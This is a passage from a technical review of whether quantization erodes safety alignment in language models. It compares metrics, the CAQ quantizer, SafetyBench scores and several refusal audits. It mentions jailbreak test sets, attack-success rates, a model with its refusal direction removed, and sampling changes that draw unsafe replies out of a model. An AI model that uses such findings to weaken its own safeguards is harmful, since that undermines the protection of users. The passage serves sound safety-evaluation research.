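The team tested 28 builds of a Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a coding model. Across all builds, higher KL went with lower scores (rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral, where −1 is a perfect inverse ranking). Among the builds closest to the original, the correlation was 0.00 for Qwen and a non-significant −0.24 for Devstral. In those builds, KL correlated more strongly with the number of flips (0.94 and 0.55) than with their direction (−0.14 and −0.41).

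Some of that collapse comes from the method, because the team defined "close to the original" by a KL cutoff below which the correlation was not significant. Each group also had only 16 or 17 builds. A second definition, based on keeping 99% of the original's score, gave similar results, but it leaves so little variation in score that benchmark noise could hide a real relationship. The finding that KL mostly measures the volume of change is more reliable, because KL is calculated without using the correct answers. The calculation also doesn't involve the base model unless it is one of the two models compared.

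### Why the distance to both models matters

Convergence depends on whether flips move A toward or away from the base, B. A flip toward B isn't always a change for the worse, since B may refuse some requests that A answers. Suppose each response gets one of two labels, and A's and B's labels differ on 200 of 400 requests. Quantization changes none of B's labels, so Q(B) matches B. Three quantized builds of A each flip 40 labels.

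| Where the 40 flips fall | Labels that differ from A | Labels that differ from Q(B) |
|---|---|---|
| All where A and B disagreed | 40 | 160 |
| Half and half | 40 | 200 |
| All where A and B agreed | 40 | 240 |

All three builds are equally far from A, but the first has moved toward the base, the second has come no closer, and the third has moved away. A study that compares Q(A) only with A can't tell them apart. (Wee and colleagues go a step further and build distances to both models into the quantizer's loss.)

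The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose that on one request A refuses 70% of the time and the quantized base refuses 20% of the time. A build that refuses 50% of the time and one that refuses 86% of the time both have a KL divergence of about 0.08 from A. But their divergences from the quantized base are 0.19 and 1.10, compared with 0.53 for A.

KL divergence isn't a true distance, so these figures can't show what share of the way a build has moved from A to the base. The build that refuses 50% of the time has covered 20 of the 50 percentage points, or 40% of the way. KL measured from A gives 0.08 out of 0.58, or 14%. KL measured from the base has fallen from 0.53 to 0.19, which would put it at 64%. With a true distance, going through an intermediate point can't be shorter than going direct, but with KL it can. The divergence from A to this build is 0.08 and from the build to the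 base is 0.22, which add up to 0.31 before rounding, while the direct divergence from A to the base is 0.58.

Total variation and the square root of Jensen-Shannon divergence avoid both problems. Each gives the same distance in both directions, and going through a third model never gives a smaller total than the direct distance. With total variation, the distance from A to Q(A) plus the distance from Q(A) to Q(B) equals the direct distance from A to Q(B) only if every probability in Q(A) lies between the other two models' probabilities. The direct distance here is 0.50. The build that refuses 50% of the time matches it, with 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50, while the build that refuses 86% of the time exceeds it, with 0.16 + 0.66 = 0.82. Any excess comes from movement that did not lead toward the base, including movement into gibberish.

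Moving closer to the base still doesn't prove that rounding restored it, because low-confidence decisions flip first. Suppose A is less confident on the requests where it disagrees with B, and undirected noise flips 15% of those 200 labels and 5% of the other 200. That again makes 40 flips, 30 toward the base and 10 away from it, so the number of labels that differ from Q(B) falls from 200 to 180. A researcher would need to find a larger fall before attributing it to anything beyond noise. Even near-identical builds can produce some flips.

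## Contrastive Alignment Quantization: measuring against both the aligned and the base model

Wee and colleagues built a quantizer, Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ), to keep a 4-bit model close to the aligned model and away from the base model. They also scored the base model, the aligned model and a range of 4-bit builds on SafetyBench, so readers can see where each build falls between the two references.

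### The pull and the push

CAQ rounds activations as well as weights to 4 bits, which usually does more damage than rounding the weights alone. To limit the damage, it multiplies each layer's weights W by a matrix T and the layer's inputs X by the inverse of T:

WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

At full precision the two matrices cancel out, but they change the values being rounded and therefore the rounding errors. CAQ adjusts T without further fine-tuning the weights, so it has little room to teach the model anything new and mostly chooses among possible rounding errors.

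The adjustment uses 128 samples of Wikipedia text, with no harmful requests among them. For each sample, CAQ goes through four steps:

1. The base, aligned and quantized models each predict the next token.
2. For the pull, CAQ takes the 500 tokens that the aligned model rates most likely. It renormalises the aligned and quantized models' probabilities, which means rescaling them to sum to 1 over those 500 tokens, and computes the KL divergence between them.
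3. For the push, it takes the 500 tokens on which the aligned and base models' probabilities differ most, renormalises again, and computes the KL divergence between the base and the quantized model.
4. It combines the two and adjusts T to make the result smaller:

loss = KL(aligned‖quantized) − 0.75 × KL(base‖quantized)

Llama-3.1 has about 128,000 possible tokens, so the push leaves out more than 99% of them. The two reference models differ very little on most of those, and Wee and colleagues wanted to keep thousands of tiny differences from outweighing the few large ones.

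Here is an invented example in which CAQ uses two tokens instead of 500:

| Next token | Base | Aligned | Build 1 | Build 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 10% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| "The" | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| "Sure" | 40% | 5% | 20% | 0.1% |
| All others | 20% | 5% | 10% | 9.9% |

The pull uses "Sorry" and "The", the aligned model's two most likely tokens. The push uses "Sorry" and "Sure", the tokens on which the aligned and base models differ most. Build 1 has a pull divergence of 0.02 and a push divergence of 0.46, so its loss is about −0.33. A perfect copy of the aligned model would have a lower loss, −1.18, as it should. But Build 2 has an even lower loss, −3.46, although it is not a perfect copy.

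Wee and colleagues give an incorrect proof that the loss is lowest when the quantized model matches the aligned one exactly, for a version of the loss that uses the whole vocabulary and a weight of 1. If the base model gives a token a much higher probability than the aligned model does, the loss keeps falling as the quantized model's probability for that token approaches zero. Adding "Sure" to the pull toward the aligned model wouldn't prevent this, because the push away from the base model would still be stronger for that token.

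In practice, the pull and the limited freedom of T seem to keep the 500-token version stable. At a weight of 1, its perplexity was 8.43, while a version that compared the whole vocabulary reached 69,031. Wee and colleagues attribute the jump to noise from rare tokens, though the missing minimum may also have contributed.

### Using the same tokens to measure convergence

Since Build 2 beats a perfect copy, the loss would make a poor measure of convergence. The way CAQ chooses its tokens is more useful. A researcher could let A and B pick the 500 tokens at each position, then record the probabilities that all four models give to those tokens. A token-level version of the retained gap would be

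Σ (Q(A) − Q(B)) × (A − B) / Σ (A − B)²

where each letter stands for that model's probability for one token, and the sums run over all the chosen tokens and positions. Tokens on which A and B differ most count most. If quantization left the base in the example unchanged, Build 1 would score 0.59 and Build 2 would score 1.05.

This measure should use the original probabilities. Suppose a broken model gives "Sorry" 1.2% and "Sure" 0.1%, and spreads the rest over gibberish. The ratio is still twelve to one, as in the aligned model, so renormalising over those two tokens would make the broken model look identical to the aligned one.

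Wikipedia passages are reasonable for adjusting a quantizer, but a test of refusal should also change the text to harmful requests, scored along replies from both A and B. Even then, a value below 1 wouldn't prove a return to the base model, because undirected noise can also shrink the measured gap.

### Where the 4-bit builds fall

A simple way to place a build between its references is

position = (Q(A) − B) / (A − B)

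which is 1 at the aligned model's score and 0 at the base's. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. General tasks are an average over 11 benchmarks, and DuQuant, QuaRot, SpinQuant and OSTQuant are other methods that transform the weights and activations before rounding.

| Model | Perplexity | General tasks | SafetyBench | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, 16 bits | 7.23 | 68.0% | 62.6 | 1 |
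| CAQ | 8.41 | 65.5% | 60.1 | 0.80 |
| OSTQuant | 8.29 | 65.3% | 57.5 | 0.59 |
| SpinQuant | 8.57 | 64.6% | 54.9 | 0.37 |
| QuaRot | 8.81 | 63.0% | 54.8 | 0.37 |
| DuQuant | 9.22 | 62.3% | 51.6 | 0.11 |
| Base, 16 bits | 6.14 | 67.2% | 50.3 | 0 |
| Round-to-nearest | 118.39 | 34.9% | 37.5 | −1.04 |
| GPTQ | 60.80 | 36.5% | 36.6 | −1.11 |

CAQ extends OSTQuant. With only the pull toward the aligned model, it scored 57.5 on SafetyBench, the same as OSTQuant, so the push away from the base model appears to add 2.6 points. The true gain may be smaller, because Wee and colleagues report results for the weight and number of tokens that scored best on SafetyBench itself. Scores also varied unevenly with the weight: 58.1 at 0.5, 60.1 at 0.75 and 59.0 at 1.

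Position is also sensitive to small errors when the two reference scores are close. Mistral-7B's base scored 56.1 and its aligned version 59.8, so a one-point error in a build's score would move its position by 0.27.

### Collapse to guessing

In the paper that introduced the benchmark, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *SafetyBench*, give the score for random guessing as 36.7. Round-to-nearest builds landed close to that for every model in Wee and colleagues' main table:

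| Model | Base | Aligned | Round-to-nearest | Perplexity after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 62.6 | 37.5 | 118 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.7 | 50.0 | 35.9 | 868 |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.9 | 69.4 | 36.5 | 5,453 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.1 | 59.8 | 38.3 | 41 |

The four base models' scores differ by up to 19 points, but the rounded models all score within 2 points of guessing. If rounding had turned these models back into their base models, their scores would have differed as the base models' scores do. Qwen2's score fell 25 points below its base model's. Llama-3.1's accuracy on MMLU also fell from 68% to 26%, about what guessing would give on four-option questions.

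Wee and colleagues put the worst losses under plain rounding in the categories that safety training targets, such as offensiveness and illegal activities, which would fit their claim that quantized models revert. Their figures for Llama-3.1 don't support that pattern:

| Category | Guessing | Base | Aligned | DuQuant | Round-to-nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 49.5 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 50.0 | 49.9 |
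| Unfairness and bias | 49.9 | 55.5 | 70.9 | 61.9 | 50.5 |
| Physical health | 34.5 | 57.3 | 73.8 | 65.1 | 41.8 |
| Mental health | 28.0 | 46.9 | 60.7 | 42.5 | 26.3 |
| Illegal activities | 26.0 | 46.7 | 56.4 | 46.9 | 28.2 |
| Ethics and morality | 36.4 | 50.2 | 63.5 | 49.9 | 36.6 |
| Privacy and property | 27.6 | 47.9 | 57.8 | 47.2 | 24.9 |

Under plain rounding, the offensiveness score fell by only 6.9 points, the least of any category. The aligned model already scored close to chance there, so its score had little room to fall. The largest fall, 34.4 points, was in mental health.

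One of the base model's scores also looks wrong. Its 69.4 for offensiveness is identical to Qwen2's base score in the same column, and its seven category scores average 53.4, while the published overall score is 50.3. The overall score weights categories by their number of questions, but in every other Llama-3.1 row it differs from the unweighted average by less than a point. If 53.4 is closer to the correct overall score, CAQ's position drops from 0.80 to 0.73, and DuQuant falls below the base model.

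### Reversion or milder damage?

The DuQuant build still works and scores almost the same as the base model, so it is the best candidate for reversion in the table. It is within a point of the base on illegal activities, ethics, and privacy, but 4 points below it on mental health. On bias and physical health, it is a little under halfway between the base and aligned models.

The other columns in the main table point to general damage. The base predicts Wikipedia text better than the aligned model does, so a model that was turning back into its base should show lower perplexity, but perplexity rose in all seven builds. All seven also did worse on general tasks than both the aligned model and the base, and the five that still worked rank in the same order on general tasks as on SafetyBench. An aligned model that guessed on 42% of the questions would score 51.6, the same as DuQuant.

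Still, general damage probably doesn't explain the whole loss. DuQuant lost 42% of the aligned model's lead over guessing on SafetyBench, but on general tasks it lost only about 17% of that model's lead over the collapsed round-to-nearest build. SafetyBench questions may be more sensitive to rounding, or fine-tuned behaviour may be more fragile than the abilities the base model already had. It would help to check whether the changed answers moved toward the base model's, including its wrong ones.

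### The missing quantized base

A position is not a retained gap, because it leaves out Q(B), and Wee and colleagues tested every base model at 16 bits only. For DuQuant on Llama-3.1, the missing score could be almost anything between guessing and 50.3, and the retained gap depends heavily on it:

| What DuQuant might do to the base | Q(B) | Retained gap |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it unchanged | 50.3 | 0.11 |
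| Cut its lead over guessing by the same proportion as the aligned model's | 44.5 | 0.58 |
| Lower it by the same 11 points | 39.3 | 1.00 |

Rounding probably affects the base model too, since it made the aligned model worse at general tasks that the base also does well. Running the same quantizers on the four base models would test this and take little work, although CAQ would need some adaptation because it has no obvious target when the model being quantized is the base itself.

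Two other studies did quantize both a base and an aligned model. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 and a fine-tuned version of it, TÜLU 2, at 7 and 13 billion parameters. The researchers quantized the models with 8-bit LLM.int8() and 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ, and measured toxicity, social bias and truthfulness. They concluded that quantization left toxicity and bias largely unchanged. Fine-tuning had brought toxicity close to zero, and if quantization doesn't change either model's toxicity much, the gap between them can't close much. This result is therefore evidence against the two models converging in toxicity.

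The base isn't always the worse model. In their results on BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes, the unquantized 13B base had a bias score of 7.2 and the fine-tuned model had 8.4, so a return to the base would have looked like an improvement.

Xu and colleagues also found that a collapsed model can score as safe. They compressed some models by pruning, which deletes weights. When they deleted the smallest weights from the 13B base model, its toxicity score dropped almost to zero at high compression because its output was no longer language.

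In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) quantized Llama 2 13B and its chat version with GPTQ and AWQ, then compared each quantized model with its own original on eight measures, including toxicity, privacy, fairness and ethics. At 8 bits the scores hardly changed for either model, which implies that most of the gap between them survived. At 3 bits several measures got much worse, but the main low-bit comparison omits the base model, even though base scores would be most informative at low precision.

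Hong and colleagues did record refusals, but in an unusual sense. Many of their prompts call for a set answer, such as "agree" or "disagree", and they counted any other reply as a refusal. They also counted refusals on privacy questions as safe, so a model that answered all of those questions with gibberish would score very well on privacy.

Neither study tested whether the models refuse harmful requests, and there seems to be no published comparison of all four models that does.

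### Choosing a safe answer is not refusing

SafetyBench doesn't test refusal either. It consists of 11,435 multiple-choice questions, one of which asks for safe ways to keep food from drying out in a microwave. A model's answer to that question doesn't show whether it would refuse to help someone build a weapon.

Scores on the benchmark also depend on how researchers run it. The chat version of Llama-2-7B scored 58.8 in the benchmark's original English tests but 50.0 in Wee and colleagues' tests, probably because the prompts or scoring differed. That 8.8-point gap is larger than the 7.3-point gap between the chat version and its base model in the same table.

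Wee and colleagues defend SafetyBench as a proxy because its scores correlate with the safety of written replies. The evidence is a small experiment that Zhang and colleagues ran when they introduced the benchmark. They rewrote 70 of the harder Chinese questions as ordinary requests, gave them to six chat models, and judged the replies by hand. Models that were more accurate on the original questions also tended to write safer replies, with a correlation of 0.91 for open-ended requests.

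But the models differed much less in their written replies. Multiple-choice accuracy ranged from 22.9% to 78.6%, while the share of open-ended replies that were safe ranged from 75.7% to 91.4%. A quantized model that loses several points on SafetyBench may therefore behave almost the same in conversation. All six were working chat models, so the correlation may not hold for a base model or one damaged by quantization.

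## Scoring refusal and harm: two audits of quantized models

Counting refusals requires labelling each reply, usually with a list of keywords or another language model. In an audit of quantized models, Kadadekar found builds whose refusal rate had fallen by as much as 68 percentage points. A second audit, *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, by Abbas, Zia and Windridge, found that labelling errors can be mistaken for effects of quantization. Both audits compare quantized models with their unquantized versions, so neither tests whether quantized models converge on their base models. Testing that would require the same kind of labels for the base models too.

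### Fewer refusals at the same quality

Kadadekar wanted to know whether a developer can skip safety tests when a quantized model still does well on quality tests. The audit covers six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each in a series of GGUF builds and most also in AWQ and GPTQ builds. Of the 51 pairs of model and precision, six serve as references, which leaves 45 comparisons. The reference is the 16-bit model for the four smaller models and the 8-bit GGUF build for the two larger ones.

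Each build answered 735 ordinary prompts, on tasks such as summarizing and coding, and 468 safety prompts. The safety prompts included 120 jailbreaks and 100 plainly harmful requests from the AdvBench set. The main quality measure, BERTScore, measures how close a reply is in meaning to a reference text.

In nine builds, refusals fell by at least 10 points while BERTScore fell by less than 2 points or rose. A tenth build narrowly missed the BERTScore limit.

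| Model | Build | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S (GGUF, about 3.5 bits) | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
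| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K (GGUF, about 2.5 bits) | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K (GGUF, about 2.5 bits) | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), which describes the same runs and has not been peer reviewed, gives 18.3 points as the smallest change in refusals that the tests could reliably detect. Only the first five rows show a larger change.

All 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds refused less often than their references, including the four Qwen builds that aren't in the table. Refusal rates fell much less in GGUF builds with a similar number of bits. The 1-billion-parameter Llama refused 90.5% of the harmful prompts as a Q4_K_M GGUF build (about 4.85 bits per weight) and 31.8% as an AWQ build (about 4 bits per weight).

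This may not be due to AWQ and GPTQ alone, because the quantizer wasn't the only thing that differed. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in llama.cpp and the others in separate programs, and doesn't say whether all of them put the prompts into the same chat template. The quality scores also suggest that something besides rounding changed. After GPTQ, the small Llama's score for matching the wording of reference texts rose by 27.3 points, and rounding errors don't usually improve a model that much. Banterhearts attributes the rise to the model writing long harmful answers where it used to write short refusals, but the quality tests consisted of ordinary tasks, which gave the model little to refuse.

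A different prompt format could have both raised the quality scores and lowered the refusal rate. Running the 16-bit Llama in the same program as the AWQ build, with the same template, would show how much of the 62-point drop comes from rounding.

### What the keyword count missed

The refusal rates in the table come from matching replies against about 15 patterns. Kadadekar describes the labels of a language-model judge, Gemma 3 12B, as the primary ones, but the figures in Banterhearts show that the large drops are keyword results. By keywords, the GPTQ build of the small Llama fell from 93.6% to 25.5%. By the judge's labels it fell by 44 points, to 55.7%. That is still a large loss, but the build went from refusing nearly everything to refusing about half, and not a quarter. (The number of replies the judge labelled varied between builds, so a small part of the difference may come from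 the prompts.)

Mistral-7B is a more worrying case because its 4-bit GGUF build refused 22% of harmful prompts according to the keyword list but 93% according to the judge. If the judge is even roughly right, the keyword list misses most of Mistral's refusals, and a small change in phrasing could produce the drops of 11 to 16 points in three of the ten rows.

Across the 45 comparisons, when a build lost more refusals, its remaining refusals tended to be longer and to open in more varied ways. The correlation between the change in refusal rate and the change in the share of one-off openings was −0.78. In the GPTQ build of the small Llama, the most common opening's share of refusals fell by about 34 points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. Searching for a short list of stock phrases will therefore miss more refusals in such a build than in the original.

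Some of this variety comes from having fewer refusals, because an opening that appears four times among 200 refusals may appear only once among 50. The correlation therefore overstates how much the wording changed.

Kadadekar also had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies. It agreed with Gemma on 89.9% of them overall, 91.1% for AdvBench requests and 86.1% for jailbreaks, and none of the ten builds changed category. This is fairly good evidence that the choice of judge matters little here. But the published drops for those ten builds come from keyword matching, and the paper doesn't report either judge's refusal rates for them. The reported kappa of 0.873 probably overstates the judges' agreement. With yes-or-no labels, 91.1% agreement can't produce a kappa much above 0.82, so the higher figure most likely comes from pooling tasks that use different labels.

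Agreement between keywords and judges was far worse. *Conclusive Report 134-137*, an earlier summary from the same project, gives a kappa of 0.147 overall and 0.013 on AdvBench, the latter almost exactly chance level. Kappa can be low when nearly every reply has the same label, so the keyword counts may still be useful, but the two methods rarely agreed on which replies were the exceptions.

### phi-2 and the meaning of a lost refusal

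Measured by keyword matching, the GPTQ build of phi-2 refused 3.2% of harmful prompts, 55.5 percentage points less than the original model, which therefore refused about 59%. Banterhearts lists phi-2 as trained on human feedback but gives no source, and Microsoft is generally understood to have released the model without that training. If so, phi-2 had little or no training in refusal, and most of its refusals came from pretraining, as in the base models that Kissane and colleagues tested.

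Losing those refusals could not then be a return to the base model, because phi-2 would be more or less a base model already. It would instead be a rare glimpse of how quantization affects B. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the base version of the small Llama behaved like phi-2, refusing 58.6% of harmful prompts before GPTQ and 3.2% after. The aligned Llama went from 93.6% to 25.5%. Against the unquantized base, the quantized Llama looks worse than fully reverted, since it refuses 33 points less often than the base does. But the retained gap is

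(25.5 − 3.2) / (93.6 − 58.6) = 0.64

so nearly two-thirds of the difference that fine-tuning made would have survived. The real figure could be quite different, because nobody measured the Llama base. The judge also credits the quantized phi-2 with refusing 41.9% of prompts, so the true fall in phi-2 was probably much smaller than 55 points.

Kadadekar compared each model's refusal direction before and after quantization. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ build, including the ones that lost most of their refusals. This doesn't settle whether those models returned to their base, because Kissane and colleagues found that a refusal direction taken from a chat model also works in its base model. A model could therefore revert to its base and keep much the same direction.

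### Audits that found smaller losses

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, come close to contradicting Kadadekar on AWQ. They tested nine chat models at 16 bits, with 8-bit GPTQ and with 4-bit AWQ, and used six safety models to label about 322,000 replies. They measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. With 4-bit AWQ, attack success stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. It rose most clearly, from 18.5% to 36.0%, in SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety to begin with. AWQ evidently doesn't destroy refusal in general, so the software or the template is a more plausible cause of the collapse in the small Llama.

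*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) also found modest changes at 4 bits. On 1,067 deliberately difficult prompts, AWQ lowered the share of safe replies from 93.1% to 89.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 84.8% to 83.1% in Mistral-7B. Another 4-bit method, QUIK, had no measurable effect on Llama but lowered Mistral's share by 8.4 points. The better method therefore depended on the model, and a later version of the study, with 66 quantized variants, also found no method that was consistently best.

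Those figures come from a language-model judge, which agreed with human labels 92% of the time. For a few builds, five linguists also read the replies and sorted them into four categories. QuIP# is a quantizer that rounds weights in groups. The last row is a Llama model with its refusal direction deliberately removed.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Safe | Unsafe | Ambiguous | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 90.6% | 7.4% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
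| QUIK, 4 bits | 90.8% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 78.8% | 13.5% | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| 16 bits, refusal direction removed | 58.7% | 37.0% | 2.8% | 1.5% |

The 2-bit build's share of safe replies fell by about 12 points. Only half of the lost replies became unsafe, and most of the rest became gibberish or repetition. Counting only safe replies would therefore have made the build look twice as dangerous as it was. For comparison, the last row shows results from the same test for a model that refuses much less often but still writes sensibly.

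*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* supports Kadadekar on the narrower point that good quality scores do not guarantee safety. Among the eleven models tested, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals when its perplexity had risen by only 3%. The bit width at which refusals collapsed varied by up to four bits between model families.

The audits also disagree partly because they don't all sample replies the same way. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Prasad and Pal found that a higher temperature could leave the average attack success nearly unchanged while making individual decisions much less stable. Their instability measure reached 53.0% for one model at temperature 1. Quantization and temperature did not consistently worsen each other's effects.

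The rule for combining several replies into one score can matter even more. *Q-resafe* (2025) generates 49 replies to each request under different sampling settings, and shows an example in which lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 was enough to get an unsafe reply from Llama-2-7B-chat. If each of 49 independent replies had a 2% chance of being harmful, and one harmful reply counted as a successful attack, the attack success rate would be 63%. *Q-resafe* also varies the text that the quantizer uses, including openly harmful data, so a loss of safety in those tests may come from the data rather than the rounding.

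### How labelling errors create an effect

Missed refusals have little effect on a comparison between models if the detector misses the same share in every model. They distort the comparison when quantization changes that share, which Abbas and colleagues express as an equation.

Let π be a model's true refusal rate. The detector's sensitivity, s, is the share of real refusals that it finds, and its specificity, c, is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. The measured rate is then

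m = s × π + (1 − c) × (1 − π)

The first part is the refusals the detector finds, and the second is the other replies it mistakes for refusals. Use 1 for the full-precision model and 2 for the quantized one. Suppose first that the detector makes the same errors on both. The second model's measured rate would be s₁ × π₂ + (1 − c₁) × (1 − π₂), and subtracting the first model's measured rate leaves

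(s₁ + c₁ − 1) × (π₂ − π₁)

For any detector better than chance, the bracket on the left lies between 0 and 1. Constant errors can therefore shrink a real change but can't create one or reverse it.

Now let the detector have its actual error rates on the quantized model, s₂ and c₂. Finding a different share of the real refusals adds (s₂ − s₁) × π₂, and a different specificity subtracts (c₂ − c₁) × (1 − π₂). The full equation is

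m₂ − m₁ = (s₁ + c₁ − 1) × (π₂ − π₁) + (s₂ − s₁) × π₂ − (c₂ − c₁) × (1 − π₂)

The last two terms don't depend on any real change in behaviour. In this invented example, quantization makes a model phrase its refusals differently, so a keyword list finds 70% of them instead of 95%:

| Model | True refusal rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 80% | 95% | 95% | 77% |
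| Quantized, new phrasing | 80% | 70% | 95% | 57% |
| Quantized, new phrasing and more refusals | 85% | 70% | 95% | 60% |

In the second row, the measured refusal rate falls by 20 points although the model refuses exactly as often as before. In the third, the measured rate falls by 17 points even though the model refuses more often. If the detector had found only 70% of refusals at both precisions, a true fall of 20 points would have been measured as 13, which is too small but in the right direction.

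*When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026), cited by Abbas and colleagues, reports that compressing the KV cache of Qwen2.5-3B lowered the refusal rate measured by keywords but not the rate measured by a classifier.

### Checking the detectors against people

Abbas and colleagues tested eight chat models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, each at 16 bits, at 8 bits with LLM.int8() and at 4 bits with NF4. They gave every model the 520 AdvBench requests at each precision, which produced 12,480 replies. Two people labelled 90 replies to AdvBench requests and 10 to harmless requests, without knowing which model or precision had produced them.

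Their first detector, which looked for 30 phrases in the first 200 characters of a reply, found only 33.3% of the refusals that people had identified. It missed many of the others because one family of models wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which the list didn't match, or because the refusal began after a long preamble. The researchers had deliberately added 20 such replies to the sample, so 33.3% is not the share that the detector would find in general. It found 60% of the refusals among the other replies.

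The corrected detector handles both kinds of apostrophe and searches the whole reply. It found 80% of the human-labelled refusals, and 80% of the replies it flagged were refusals. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier that labels refusal and harm separately, found 95% of refusals, and 83% of its flags were correct. It was weaker on harmful answers, where it found 82% and 79% of its flags were correct.

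The human labels covered less than 1% of the replies, so the researchers used them to adjust the automatic labels. They sorted all the replies into four groups, according to whether the corrected detector found a refusal and whether another classifier, Llama Guard 3, judged the reply harmful. Within each group, the human labels gave the share of true refusals. An invented example shows how this works:

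| Detector and classifier labels | Refusals according to people | Share of replies at 16 bits | Share of replies at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, safe | 95% | 55% | 50% |
| Refusal, harmful | 50% | 3% | 3% |
| No refusal, safe | 40% | 12% | 13% |
| No refusal, harmful | 10% | 30% | 34% |

The refusal rate measured by the detector falls from 58% at 16 bits to 53% at 4 bits. Weighting each group's human-labeled refusal rate by its share of the replies gives 61.6% and 57.6%, a fall of 4 points instead of 5. Some of the replies that the detector stopped flagging were still refusals.

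The real results, pooled over the eight models, look much the same:

| Measure | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Change at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, corrected keywords | 58.0% | 59.4% | 53.3% | −4.7 |
| Refusal, WildGuard | 59.2% | 60.9% | 55.0% | −4.2 |
| Refusal, adjusted to human labels | 63.6% | 64.8% | 60.0% | −3.6 |
| Harmful compliance, adjusted to human labels | 28.0% | 27.0% | 30.6% | +2.6 |

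The 4-bit models refused less often by every method, but the keyword count exaggerates the danger. It showed a 4.7-point drop in refusals. About 2.6 of those points became harmful answers, and 1.0 became harmless replies that weren't refusals. The other 1.1 points were still refusals, which the detector missed.

The adjusted figures assume that, within each group, the shares of true refusals and of harmful answers are the same at every precision, which is hard to check. The equation shows why this kind of assumption is risky, although sorting replies by two tools makes it less risky than relying on one. If the share of harmful answers were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits than at 16 bits in every group, the rise in harmful compliance would disappear. If it were 2.6 points higher, the rise would double. The 51 human labels from those two precisions give a difference of 4.9 points, with a 95% interval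 from −23.1 to 31.0, which is too wide to rule out either possibility. The published interval for the rise, 1.7 to 3.5 points, is narrow only because it leaves out uncertainty about the assumption.

The two human annotators also disagreed about how to label responses (kappa was 0.38 before they settled their differences), so even the human labels are a rough standard.

The corrected detector's results differ widely from model to model:

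| Model | Refusal rate at 16 bits | Change at 4 bits | Prompts whose label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 4.8% | −4.0 | 4.4% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 14.4% | −9.8 | 11.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63.1% | −18.5 | 28.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 90.6% | −6.2 | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 91.5% | +1.0 | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 98.3% | −0.4 | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | −0.8 | 0.8% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.2% | +1.2 | 2.7% |

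SmolLM2-1.7B alone accounts for half of the average fall. The two models that refused almost everything barely changed, which could mean that their refusals have wide margins or that AdvBench is too easy to reveal a loss. Llama-3.2-1B lost 62 to 68 points in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds. The two audits used different quantizers and prompts, but the gap between their results is still very large for 4-bit versions of the same model.

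### When one of the models is a base model

The same equation applies to the alignment gap if the base model B replaces model 1 and the aligned model A replaces model 2. None of these audits included this calculation, so what follows is an inference from their results.

If a detector had the same error rates on all four models, the retained gap would be exactly right. The gap between Q(A) and Q(B) and the gap between A and B would both shrink by the factor s + c − 1, which cancels when one is divided by the other. A mediocre detector with constant error rates would therefore be good enough for measuring the retained gap, but not for measuring each model's rate.

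Scoring errors are unlikely to be equal across models, because base models often ramble or continue the prompt. If a base model writes both sides of a conversation, a detector that searches the whole reply could find "I can't" in the invented user's words. A judge that must choose between refusal and compliance may call a rambling reply a refusal because it gives no help. A harm classifier may react to the wording of a request that the base model merely copied. Two precisions of one model usually produce similar kinds of replies, so a judge's errors probably differ more between A and B than between A and Q(A).

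Suppose A truly refuses 90% of requests, Q(A) refuses 50%, and B and Q(B) both refuse 10%, so half the gap between A and B remains after quantization. The detector's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, except where the table lists other values.

| Detector | A | B | Q(A) | Q(B) | Retained gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Same errors on every model | 86% | 14% | 50% | 14% | 0.50 |
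| Specificity of 75% on B and Q(B) | 86% | 32% | 50% | 32% | 0.33 |
| The same, and sensitivity of 70% on Q(A) | 86% | 32% | 37.5% | 32% | 0.10 |

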